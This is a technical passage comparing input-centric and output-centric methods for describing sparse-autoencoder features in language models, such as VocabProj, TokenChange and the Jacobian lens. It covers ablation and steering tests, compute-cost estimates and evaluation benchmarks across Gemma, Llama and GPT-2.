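The chosen projection scored highest in both models, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could be due to chance. A larger test kept the decoder direction and compared the two token matrices on 700 features. The unembedding scored higher than the embedding in Gemma (0.41 vs. 0.37), Llama (0.14 vs. 0.12) and GPT-2 (0.20 vs. 0.13), but these intervals also overlap.

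Gemma 2 and GPT-2 have tied embeddings, meaning that they use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Any difference between the variants in those two models must therefore come from how the experiment processed the matrix, such as by normalising it, or from chance. Only the Llama result compares two separate matrices, and the difference there was 0.02.

The choice of score is a bigger problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues selected an output-centric method by how well its labels predict activating inputs, and never compared the four variants on their effect on the output. The encoder and embedding didn't do best on this input-based test, even though together they indicate which tokens activate the feature. The small samples may explain that result as much as the projection does. Theory supports using the decoder and unembedding more strongly than this experiment does, because the feature's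 direct effect on the logits goes through those weights.

### How many features have a readable token list?

Liu and Deng kept the encoder and embedding projection that Gur-Arieh and colleagues dropped, and treated the two as answers to separate questions. The decoder and unembedding indicate which output tokens a feature promotes. The encoder and embedding indicate which input tokens tend to activate it:

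$$a_i = W_E\,e_i$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding, with one row per token. Neither projection needs any text or an explainer model, so Liu and Deng could apply both to every feature in every layer of Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B.

They then had to decide automatically whether a token list was coherent. After comparing 23 possible measures, they chose three that overlapped only moderately:

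- **Spelling.** This measure averages, over all pairs of the top ten tokens, one minus the number of single-character edits needed to turn one token into the other, divided by the length of the longer token. "Trust" and "trust" score 0.8.
- **Embedding similarity.** This is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the top ten tokens. It is high when the model represents the tokens in similar ways.
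- **Concentration.** Liu and Deng turn the top 100 scores into probabilities $p_k$ and compute their entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. The entropy is near zero when one token dominates and reaches its maximum, about 4.605, when all 100 are equal.

A feature counts as "semantic" if it meets all three requirements. One such feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2 9B has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen" among its top tokens. The spelling requirement favours variants of a single word, so a list of clearly related words with different spellings can fail. For example, "coffee" and "tea" score only about 0.17.

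On average across layers, 24.01% of features in Gemma-2 2B and 25.62% in Gemma-2 9B passed with the decoder and unembedding. None of the three measures has a natural cutoff, so Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median for one layer, two-thirds of the way through the model. Setting the thresholds at the 25th percentile would have doubled the pass rate to about 50%, and setting them at the 75th would have cut it to about 10%. Because the pass rate depends so heavily on the thresholds, it doesn't show that the other three-quarters of features have no describable output.

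The differences between layers are more robust, as they hardly changed with the thresholds. In both Gemma models, the pass rate is high in early layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end with either projection. In Llama, the pass rate with the decoder and unembedding rises from almost zero in the early layers to more than half in the last one. With the encoder and embedding, it starts very high and falls to a negligible level after the first third of the model.

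Liu and Deng attribute the contrast to Llama's untied embeddings, which represent input and output tokens with different vectors. Llama's early features specialise in recognising input tokens, and its late features in predicting output tokens. Projecting a feature onto one set of vectors doesn't show the tokens it encodes in the other. VocabProj might therefore return a list of unrelated tokens for an early Llama feature that responds clearly to one word.

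Gemma uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to unembed output tokens, so the top output tokens of an early-layer feature are ambiguous. If they are "cat", "cats" and "Cat", the feature may be pushing the model to write "cat", or it may only encode that the current word is "cat".

To check the classification, Liu and Deng sampled 1,000 passing and 1,000 failing features from each of eight layers, for every model and projection. They showed Llama-3-70B-Instruct each feature's top five tokens and asked whether the tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Cohen's kappa between its answers and the classification averaged 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

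That agreement is high, but the failing features in the sample had failed all three tests. The sample left out features that passed one or two, which are presumably the hardest to classify, so agreement across all features would probably be lower. The judge also saw only the tokens, so it could confirm that a list was coherent but not that the feature affected the model's output.

### Removing the feature

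Liu and Deng ablated 100 semantic features from each of eight layers in Gemma-2 9B and eight layers in Llama-3.1 8B. For each feature, they found the text that activated it most strongly, cut the text off at the token where the activation peaked, and set the feature to zero. They then measured the change in the logit of the feature's top token.

Each semantic feature had a control feature from the same layer that failed all three coherence tests, was active at the same position, and had a decoder direction within 5% of the semantic feature's in length. Removing the semantic feature changed the logit more than removing its control in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for controls. In Gemma, the median for semantic features was 1.4 at layer 5 and 7.1 at layer 40.

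So the projection picks out tokens that the feature affects when the model runs, even in layer 5, several dozen layers before the output. This also makes it less likely that Gemma's early token lists reflect only the input.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The measured token was always the semantic feature's own top token, and there was no particular reason to expect the control to affect it. Liu and Deng also measured the change in the whole next-token distribution, and semantic features had far larger effects there too. But ablation removes $z_i d_i$, and the controls were matched only on the length of $d_i$. The text was the one that activated the semantic feature most, while the control only had to be active on it. Part of the gap may therefore come from the semantic features' higher activations.

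The test also recorded the size of each change without its sign, so it confirms that the feature affects the token at the top of its list, but not that the feature makes that token more likely. The test covers only the decoder side, because setting a feature to zero cannot test which inputs activate it. The only evidence for the encoder and embedding results is therefore the judge's agreement.

### Features that direct attention

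To find features that direct attention, Liu and Deng projected decoder directions into the attention layer that comes next. Attention works through several heads, each of which computes a query from the current position and a key from every position it could draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more the head draws from that position. For features $i$ and $j$ and a head with query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the match is

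$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad q_i = W_Q\,\mathrm{Norm}(d_i), \quad k_j = W_K\,\mathrm{Norm}(d_j)$$

where $n$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The score estimates how strongly a position with feature $i$ would attend to a position with feature $j$. Liu and Deng computed it for every pair of features and converted each feature's scores into shares of attention that add up to 1.

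A feature is a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten other features receive more than 95% of its attention. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, more than a quarter of the attention of the ten features that attend to it most. By these definitions, 54% of features in Gemma-2 9B and 10% in Llama-3.1 8B were query specialists, and about 6% and 1%, respectively, were key hubs.

The percentages are only a rough guide. A feature needs to qualify in only one head, and the calculation scores each feature against all the others at once, whereas a real text activates only a small fraction of them. Still, the scores seem to reflect the model's design. In Gemma 2, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers, in step with the model's alternation between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the full text. Llama has no such alternation, and its counts don't oscillate.

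When Liu and Deng removed these features, the median effect was 9 to 37 times that of a control for key hubs and 43 to 2,161 times for query specialists, depending on the layer. The absolute effects of key hubs were small, typically about a thousandth of the total attention from later positions. These controls had the same mismatch in activation.

Features with incoherent token lists tended to have higher attention scores than features with coherent lists in most layers of Gemma and in the later layers of Llama, although the two groups overlapped heavily. VocabProj can't capture a feature's effect on attention. Its explainer would still be asked to find a theme in 100 tokens, and might well give one even if the tokens were incoherent.

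The projection into attention layers doesn't yield a label either. It can show that one feature draws attention to another, but someone still has to describe both. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention that token lists also poorly describe features that track a token's position in the text. "The third word of a sentence" is a clear description, but no token stands for it.

### The layers in between

VocabProj skips other steps on the way to the output besides attention. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a later layer moves the value in the second dimension into the third. The decoder direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) then reaches the unembedding as (0.6, 0, 0.8). The feature's strongest effect is now on "bird", which scores 0.8 but scored zero under VocabProj. "War" and "market" both score 0.6.

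Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that VocabProj labels described the output better in later layers than in early ones. The logit lens has the same weakness in early layers. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while a version with a learned correction for each layer gave them earlier. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens is biased towards some tokens regardless of the text and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

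A newer technique, the Jacobian lens, replaces the assumption that later layers do nothing with an estimate of what they do. Researchers run the model on many prompts and measure how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ alters the final residual stream, at that position and at later ones. The average of these measurements is a matrix $J_\ell$. Applied to a feature, and leaving out normalisation, the projection becomes

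$$w_i = W_U\,J_\ell\,d_i$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity, this is the ordinary logit-lens calculation. Estimating the matrix takes extra computation once per layer, but reading a direction afterwards is as quick as with the logit lens. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the lens much as VocabProj uses the unembedding, ranking tokens by their match with a direction and reporting the highest and lowest.

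The Jacobian lens fixes only part of the problem. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), its readings are still noisy in early layers, and it still works mainly in single tokens, so a feature for position would be no easier to name. The lens also describes an average over many prompts, which suits a feature that has much the same effect everywhere. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty, 2026) reports few such features.

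## Writing a description from what happens when a feature is amplified

The Jacobian lens estimates how later layers respond to a small change. TokenChange, the other output-centric method that Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose, makes a large change and runs those layers. It has five steps:

1. Draw 32 random passages of 32 tokens each from the Pile.
2. Run the model on them and record every token's logit at each of the 1,024 positions.
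3. Clamp the feature to a high value $m$, run the model on the same passages and record the logits again.
4. For each token in the vocabulary, average the change in its logit over all positions.
5. Give the explainer model the 20 tokens at the top of the resulting ranking and the 20 at the bottom, and ask for a description.

If $\ell_{t,p}$ is token $t$'s logit at position $p$ and $\ell'_{t,p}$ is its logit with the feature clamped, step 4 computes

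$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{p=1}^{1024}\left(\ell'_{t,p}-\ell_{t,p}\right)$$

In a made-up example with four positions, clamping the feature raises the logit of "war" at position 1 by 3.0, from 2.0 to 5.0.

| Token | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| war | +3.0 | +2.5 | +0.5 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| bird | 0 | −0.5 | +6.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| market | +1.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
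| peace | −2.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 |

"Bird" outranks "market" because of a single position. One position has much less effect on an average over 1,024 positions, but a token that rises by 10 at a tenth of the positions still gets the same average as a token that rises by 1 everywhere. The list given to the explainer doesn't distinguish these two cases.

The average also doesn't account for how likely each token already was. If the other logits stay the same, adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 148. This raises a token's probability from 10% to 94%, but raises a one-in-a-million token only to about one in 6,700. Both changes count equally in the average, so the list may include tokens that the model would still almost never write.

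### What the amplified run adds

In the earlier small example, a later layer moved part of the decoder direction into another dimension, so the feature mainly promoted "bird", although VocabProj ranked "war" first. Clamping that feature from 0 to 10 would raise the logit of "bird" by 8 and the logits of "war" and "market" by 6 each. TokenChange would therefore rank "bird" first, even if the researcher knew nothing about the later layer. The amplified run also applies the model's usual normalisation, which VocabProj only approximates.

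Gur-Arieh and colleagues call TokenChange causal and VocabProj correlative. "Correlative" seems a little too weak for VocabProj, which calculates the feature's direct effect from the weights. But including the indirect effects requires running the model with the feature amplified, as TokenChange does.

TokenChange may still miss features that direct attention. Suppose a feature makes later positions attend more to the position where it is active. If the experimenter clamps it equally at every position, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do when they test descriptions, the attention scores of all positions rise by roughly the same amount. Attention depends on the differences between these scores, so it may hardly change.

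VocabProj and TokenChange often produce similar descriptions. Where they differ, the TokenChange description, which comes from amplifying the feature, can be more literal. For one Gemma-2 2B feature, the VocabProj description mentions self-reflection, purpose, "generalization", and themes in literature and philosophy, while the TokenChange description starts with "the term 'general'". The VocabProj explainer may have inferred an elaborate theme from a few forms of one word.

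### Clamping strength and choice of text

For a small enough clamp, the change in each logit is proportional to the size of the clamp, so the strength doesn't affect the ranking. A large clamp breaks this proportionality. The final normalisation shows why. As $m$ grows, the feature's contribution swamps everything else in the residual stream, and normalisation scales the total back to a standard size. For a feature in the last layer, the clamped logits therefore approach $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(d_i)$, which are the VocabProj scores, and

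$$\Delta_t \;\to\; w_{i,t} - \bar{\ell}_t$$

where $\bar{\ell}_t$ is the token's average logit before clamping. Tokens that were likely in the sample text then sink in the ranking simply because they had high logits to lose.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw the effects of amplifying features too strongly when they generated text to test their descriptions. They chose the strength for each feature to reach a given KL divergence, which measures how far clamping moves the model's next-token probabilities. Amplifying a feature for purchasing to a divergence of 0.5 produced a readable sentence about buying property. At 1, one continuation was little more than "buy", "purchase" and "rent" repeated. They used only 0.25 and 0.5 because the text at higher values no longer reflected probable model behaviour. A TokenChange list would not show this difference, because "purchase" could be at the top whether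 the model was writing sentences or repeating itself.

TokenChange also depends on the sample text. A feature that activates on one token in several thousand is off in nearly all of the 1,024 positions, so TokenChange mostly measures the effect of amplifying the feature where it is normally inactive. The "trade war" feature would be amplified in recipes, emails and computer code, and its effect on an article about tariffs, where the model actually uses it, would hardly influence the average. Researchers could instead clamp the feature on texts that activate it, but they would first need to search a corpus for them.

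The Jacobian lens works with very small changes, so it doesn't require choosing a clamping strength. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which introduced the lens, estimates each layer's matrix from 1,000 prompts. The matrix covers later positions too, so the lens includes words that a feature makes the model more likely to write later in the text. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* also uses the lens to approximate a direction as a sum of a few token vectors, which could give a less repetitive description than a ranking full of near-synonyms. But because the lens is linear, it can't show effects that appear only when the feature is strong.

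### Combining activating texts and output tokens

Neither kind of evidence alone is enough for a feature like "trade war", so Gur-Arieh and colleagues also combine them. One way is to give the explainer both sets of raw data in one prompt. The feature's top five activating sentences, with their activation values, go in a section marked as input, and the output tokens go in a section marked as output. The explainer then writes one or two sentences on what triggers the feature and what the feature does. It may connect the trigger and the effect if they are related, and otherwise it should state each one. The prompt includes a worked example about a neuron that activates on verbs ending in "-ing" and promotes words for movement towards something.

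The other way is to have each method produce a description from its own evidence, then join the descriptions end to end. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also had a language model summarise the separate descriptions, but the summaries did worse on every test. Pooling generally did better on tests of what activates a feature, and joining did better on tests of its effect.

A feature from layer 19 of Gemma-2 2B shows why pooling is attractive. According to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog version of the paper, the feature activates most on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and promotes "week", "weekend", "day" and "year". Joining the descriptions gives "References to political events and milestones" followed by a sentence about units of time, so the reader has to work out that the feature helps to write phrases like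 "election year". An explainer given both lists can include that link in its description, or drop one side when the link isn't obvious. Joining keeps everything, including mistakes. For example, the TokenChange description of this feature adds "programming or markup elements" to the weeks and weekends, and the joined label would include that too.

### Output tokens in Neuronpedia's labels

Neuronpedia now combines evidence in much the same way. In May 2025 it modified its version of OpenAI's older method to show the explainer the feature's top output tokens, and called the modified version *np_token-act-pair-logits*. In June it added *np_max-act-logits*, the method behind the "cities" and "say 8" labels. This method shows the explainer the top ten output tokens and 24 tokens of text around each activation peak. It attempts to replicate the labelling in Anthropic's work on attribution graphs,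 which Anthropic (2025) describes as partially revealing the internal steps a model took to produce an output.

Neuronpedia ran the new method, which draws on output tokens, on layers 16 to 25 of a set of transcoders for Gemma-2 2B, and its graphs now show the resulting labels by default. Transcoders are related to sparse autoencoders, but they imitate what a feed-forward layer computes. In November 2025, Neuronpedia also refreshed many labels for Gemma 2 autoencoders with a more general explainer. A method called *np_acts-logits-general*, which again includes the ten top output tokens, now labels features of the newer Gemma 3.

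These output tokens are computed from the weights, as in VocabProj, without amplifying the feature. The prompt's list of tokens that follow each activation peak comes from the corpus, so those tokens may differ from the ones the feature promotes. The "say 8" label came from this list, not from the output tokens. It may still be right if the feature works through later layers, and a TokenChange run could check that.

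Including output tokens in the prompt doesn't guarantee that they influence the label. Neuronpedia labels one feature in layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B "concept definitions". Eight of the feature's ten top output tokens are commas or end in one, and nine of the ten tokens it most suppresses end in a full stop, in several scripts. The feature seems to delay the end of a sentence. The label doesn't mention this, even though the explainer's prompt included the top output tokens.

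For another Gemma 3 feature, the explainer printed its reasoning where the label should be. The output tokens were a mix of scripts with no clear pattern, so the explainer wrote that "focusing solely on them might be misleading" and relied mainly on the activating texts. This was sensible for a noisy list, but it shows that a label can come mainly from activating texts even though the method's name suggests that the label reflects both kinds of evidence.

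### What amplification costs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues present TokenChange as the least compute-intensive of the three methods. They estimate that it takes $9.9 \times 10^{13}$ operations for all the feed-forward neurons in Gemma-2 2B, about a third as many as VocabProj and roughly 1/400 as many as MaxAct, but that figure doesn't fit the procedure.

Gemma-2 2B has 26 layers of 9,216 neurons, or 239,616 in total. The paper counts about $6N$ operations per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters outside the embedding, or about $1.21 \times 10^{10}$ operations for this model. MaxAct runs the model once over 25,000 texts of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens, for all the neurons together. VocabProj multiplies each neuron's vector of 2,304 numbers by an unembedding with 256,000 rows, which takes about $1.18 \times 10^{9}$ operations per neuron. TokenChange runs the model over 1,024 tokens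 separately for each neuron, with that neuron clamped.

| Method | Calculation | Result | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 3,200,000 tokens × $1.21 \times 10^{10}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ |
| VocabProj | 239,616 neurons × $1.18 \times 10^{9}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ |
| TokenChange | 239,616 neurons × 1,024 tokens × $1.21 \times 10^{10}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{18}$ | $9.9 \times 10^{13}$ |

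The first two published figures check out. For TokenChange, the calculation gives about 30,000 times the published figure, which makes it 77 times as expensive as MaxAct. The published number matches two runs in total over 32 passages of 128 tokens:

$$2 \times 32 \times 128 \times 1.21 \times 10^{10} \approx 9.9 \times 10^{13}$$

Two runs, one without the clamp and one with it, are enough for one neuron. The table seems to include these two runs only once for the whole model, rather than once for each neuron.

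The count of $6N$ is also too high, since it is the usual estimate for training, which includes a backward pass. Running the model takes about $2N$ per token. This lowers TokenChange to $1.0 \times 10^{18}$ and MaxAct to $1.3 \times 10^{16}$, and the ratio between them stays at 77. VocabProj doesn't run the model, so its compute stays the same, and MaxAct now takes about 46 times as much compute as VocabProj instead of about 140 times.

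Batching many clamped neurons saves time by using the hardware better, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it can't justify the published figure. All neurons can share one unclamped run, which the calculation above already leaves out. The layers before the clamped neuron compute the same values every time, so the experimenter can store their results and start from the neuron's own layer. Averaged over all layers, this saves about half the computation, but TokenChange would still need nearly 40 times as much as MaxAct. Clamping several neurons in the same run would save more, but it would mix their effects on the logits. To match MaxAct's computation by shortening the text alone, TokenChange would have to use only about 13 tokens per neuron.

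TokenChange still takes less computation than MaxAct for a small number of features. MaxAct processes 3.2 million tokens however many features are described, while TokenChange processes about 1,000 per feature, so the break-even point is around 3,100 features. Someone with 20 candidate features for steering would save a great deal of computation. The comparison also depends on the size of the corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put the gap at seven to eight orders of magnitude if MaxAct ran on a corpus as large as the Pile. With the corrected figure, MaxAct on that corpus would still take several hundred to a few thousand times as much computation as TokenChange. Of the two output-centric methods, only VocabProj saves computation when MaxAct uses the usual sample of 25,000 texts and the whole autoencoder is described. The Jacobian lens would add less than 1% to VocabProj's computation per feature,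 once someone has estimated the matrix for each layer.

### Explaining visual features by changing them

Amplification can also explain features that are hard to express in tokens, such as those in image models. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) use models that take both images and text as input. They steer a single visual feature while the model processes an empty image, then prompt the language part of the model to describe what it "sees". Larger language models produced better explanations, and the best explanations came from combining steering with top activating images.

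*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) turns the changed feature back into a picture. The paper studies vision encoders, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector. In these networks, the images that activate a feature most strongly often fit more than one description. For example, one feature activated on birds with pale tail feathers, but the same photographs would also fit a feature for the pose of the tail or for birds in flight.

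To separate such possibilities, they scale the feature's activation $z_{p,i}$ on patch $p$ by a factor $\gamma$:

$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,z_{p,i}\,d_i$$

A factor above 1 amplifies the feature, 0 removes it, and a negative factor reverses its sign. The change applies only to the patches that together account for at least 80% of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. A separately trained decoder then converts the patch vectors into an image. Amplifying the bird feature made the tail whiter, which suggests that the feature represents colour rather than pose.

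Gu and colleagues tested whether these reconstructions help to identify what a feature responds to. They took 1,000 features and five pairs of images for each. The two images in a pair were similar overall but differed strongly in how much they activated the feature. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra had to choose the image with the higher activation, given different kinds of evidence about the feature. Guessing would score 50%. "Top" and "bottom" stand for images with high and low activation:

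| Images and encoder | Text label | Top | Top + reconstructions | Top + bottom | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB birds, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB birds, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
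| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Adding reconstructions to top and bottom images raised accuracy in seven of the eight settings, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. With 5,000 pairs, each score has a sampling error of at least 0.6 points, so the gains across seven settings are stronger evidence than any single gain. Adding bottom images to top images alone helped more, raising accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points. The exception was ImageNet with DINOv3, where reconstructions lowered accuracy whether or not bottom images were included. ImageNet's categories differ from one another much more than bird species do, so there may be less ambiguity to resolve.

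The test also scores an intervention by how well it predicts activating inputs, so it gives little evidence about what the feature does inside the vision encoder. The pictures also depend on the decoder, and the interventions didn't always work. For patch features, they moved the monitored feature in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

The method works more reliably for features of the vector that summarises the whole image. The decoder can't take that vector as input, so Gu and colleagues use gradients to find the patch features that most influence the target feature, then move the patches along a combination of those features' decoder directions. The target feature moved in the intended direction 87.0% of the time. Moving the patches along the gradient without splitting it into features damaged the image at much lower strengths.

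Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, had less success with steering in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images. One of its features activated on pictures with a diagonal composition, but steering it gave a uniform grey-beige pattern with no consistent diagonal. Steering a feature for human figures mostly gave plain grey-blue images. They instead produced recognisable diagonals and figures by adjusting an image step by step until it activated the feature as strongly as possible.

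Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the images by eye, for a few features in one layer of one model. They also judged steering by whether it revealed what activates the feature, but a feature's effect need not resemble the input that activates it. Steering strength may also matter. Most autoencoder features had no visible effect until the strength reached 500 or 1,000, and at 1,000 one of them produced a clear picture of flowers. The researchers chose 500 because they wanted the steered images as starting points for the step-by-step method, with enough structure to guide it but not enough to determine the result. In their calibration tests, the method produced only noise when it started from random noise, so even steered images that looked uninformative helped it find a recognisable picture.

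## A controlled comparison of input-centric and output-centric descriptions

To compare input-centric and output-centric descriptions on a larger scale, Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 12,160 features and neurons from four language models and labelled them with MaxAct, VocabProj, TokenChange and several combinations. They ran two automated tests of how well the labels described what activates a feature and how the feature changes the model's output. They conclude that MaxAct does better on the first test, VocabProj and TokenChange do better on the second, and combinations do best on both. Their results support this for Gemma 2 but are less consistent for the other models.

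### Testing what activates a feature

The input test is the one that Transluce's neuron labels passed 89.8% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro writes the five activating and five neutral sentences from each label, and the researchers record the feature's highest activation in each sentence. If $A$ is the set of activating sentences, $N$ the neutral set, and $z_i(s,p)$ the feature's activation at position $p$ of sentence $s$, the label passes when

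$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s \in A}\max_p z_i(s,p) \;>\; \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s \in N}\max_p z_i(s,p)$$

Taking the maximum makes sense because many features are active on one word of a sentence and zero on the rest. But the test is coarse. Suppose the five activating sentences produce activations of 0, 0, 4, 0 and 0, and the neutral ones produce only zeros. The averages are 0.8 and 0, so the label passes, as does one whose activating sentences produce 9, 8, 10, 7 and 9.

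If each activating sentence independently has a chance $q$ of activating the feature, and the neutral sentences never do, the chance of passing is

$$1-(1-q)^5$$

A label that is right for one sentence in five ($q = 0.2$) passes 67% of the time, and one that is right for half of them passes 97% of the time. Pass rates therefore overstate how well labels predict activations, and they barely distinguish a fair label from an excellent one.

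The neutral sentences are also easy, because Gemini is told to write sentences that have nothing to do with the label. The test therefore rarely detects a label that is too broad.

Scores for neurons and autoencoder features aren't comparable either. A wrong label for a sparse feature usually produces ten activations of zero, so neither average is higher and the label fails. The chance pass rate for sparse features is therefore close to zero. A neuron has some value on every token, so one average is almost always higher, and a meaningless label should pass about half the time. A 70% pass rate for neurons is thus only about 20 points better than chance.

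### Testing what a feature does to the output

The output test has four steps:

1. Give the model three short openings: "I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:".
2. Clamp the feature at every position and let the model continue each opening for up to 25 tokens. Repeat this with four clamping values, two positive and two negative, to get 12 texts.
3. Produce two more sets of 12 texts by clamping two other features, chosen at random.
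4. Show a judge model the label and the three sets, and have it pick the set that fits the label.

The label passes if the judge picks the set from the right feature, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The judge is GPT-4o mini, which is also the explainer model.

The clamping values differ from feature to feature, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues choose each one to reach a KL divergence of 0.25 or 0.5. If $p_t$ is a token's probability without steering and $p'_t$ its probability with steering, one form of the divergence is

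$$D = \sum_t p'_t \ln\frac{p'_t}{p_t}$$

The divergence is zero when steering changes nothing. For example, suppose the model gives "war" a probability of 10%, and steering raises this while lowering every other token's probability by the same factor. A divergence of 0.25 corresponds to raising "war" to about 36%, and 0.5 to about 50%. Each target has a positive and a negative clamp. The researchers compute the divergence for the first token after each opening and average it over the three openings.

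This calibration makes the three sets about equally disturbed at the start, so the judge can't find the right one just by picking the most garbled text. It doesn't control the rest of each continuation, where one feature's effect may build up and another's may fade.

One label was "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". With positive clamps, the model wrote about a contagious epidemic, a public health emergency and an invasion of worms in a barn. With negative clamps, it wrote about two films from the 1990s, software development and other unrelated topics. The judge would have little trouble with this set, but only half of the texts contain useful evidence.

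The negative clamps also make it harder to interpret a pass. None of these autoencoders allows negative activations, so half of the texts are generated with the feature at a value it never takes on its own. If a label names something the feature suppresses, a negative clamp may make the model write about it, and the label can pass. The test therefore doesn't penalise VocabProj and TokenChange for failing to separate promotion from suppression.

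A single pass is weak evidence for another reason. Suppose that the judge recognises the right set for a share $k$ of labels and guesses at random for the rest. The pass rate $S$ is then $k + (1-k)/3$, which gives

$$k = \frac{3S-1}{2}$$

For residual-stream features in Gemma 2, correcting for lucky passes lowers the pass rate from 49.2% to 24% for MaxAct, from 56.5% to 35% for VocabProj, and from 54.9% to 32% for TokenChange. Under this simple model, just over half of the passing MaxAct labels passed by luck. Large samples average out much of this noise when comparing methods, but they don't make the result for any one feature more reliable.

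*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark for AI agents that carry out interpretability research, uses a GPT-4o judge to test steering on 20 prompts. For each prompt, the judge sees three texts in shuffled order: one from the unsteered model, one from the steered model, and one from a model pushed equally far in a random direction. It rates each text from 0 to 4 for the target concept, so it can give all three a 0 if none fits, and it flags broken text separately. The judge makes two passes over each prompt.

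The ratings separate strong effects from faint ones, and the unsteered text shows whether the concept would have appeared anyway. But the test may be easier with a random direction as the control than with another feature. Clamping another feature often gives the text its own theme, so the judge has to identify which theme matches the label, not just notice a theme.

### Models and labels in the comparison

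The autoencoders were all public. Some reconstruct the residual stream, and others the output of a feed-forward layer.

| Model | What the researchers labelled | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Features of Gemma Scope autoencoders, about 16,000 or 65,000 features each | 4,160 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Features of Llama Scope autoencoders, about 32,000 features each | 2,560 |
| GPT-2 small | Features of OpenAI autoencoders, about 32,000 or 128,000 features each | 2,880 |
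| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | Feed-forward neurons | 2,560 |

The comparison used 40 features drawn at random from each layer of each autoencoder, and 80 neurons from each layer of the Instruct model. The scores are averages across layers. For GPT-2 small, the published scores cover only the autoencoders with 32,000 features.

The MaxAct labels for autoencoder features came from Neuronpedia. To check that these labels were a fair substitute for their own, the researchers wrote new ones for 1,080 features with the same kind of procedure and ran the input test on both sets. The new labels passed 48% of the time and Neuronpedia's 46%, a difference within the margin of error. For neurons, the researchers wrote the MaxAct labels themselves from Transluce's activation data and tested Transluce's own selected labels separately.

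### Results for the three methods

The table gives the percentage of labels that passed each test. Most 95% confidence intervals extend 2 to 3 points either way.

| Features | Input: MaxAct | Input: VocabProj | Input: TokenChange | Output: MaxAct | Output: VocabProj | Output: TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2 2B, feed-forward | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
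| Llama-3.1 8B, residual | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, feed-forward | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 small, residual | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 |

MaxAct scores highest on the input test in every row, often by 20 points or more. Scores on the output test are much closer. The figures Gur-Arieh and colleagues report don't support their claim that the output-centric methods beat MaxAct on that test across all models and feature types.

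VocabProj is clearly ahead of MaxAct for Gemma's residual features and the Llama Instruct neurons, and clearly behind, by 7.6 points, for Llama's residual features. The differences in the other four rows are within the margin of error. VocabProj is slightly behind for Llama's feed-forward features and GPT-2's residual features, and slightly ahead in the remaining two rows.

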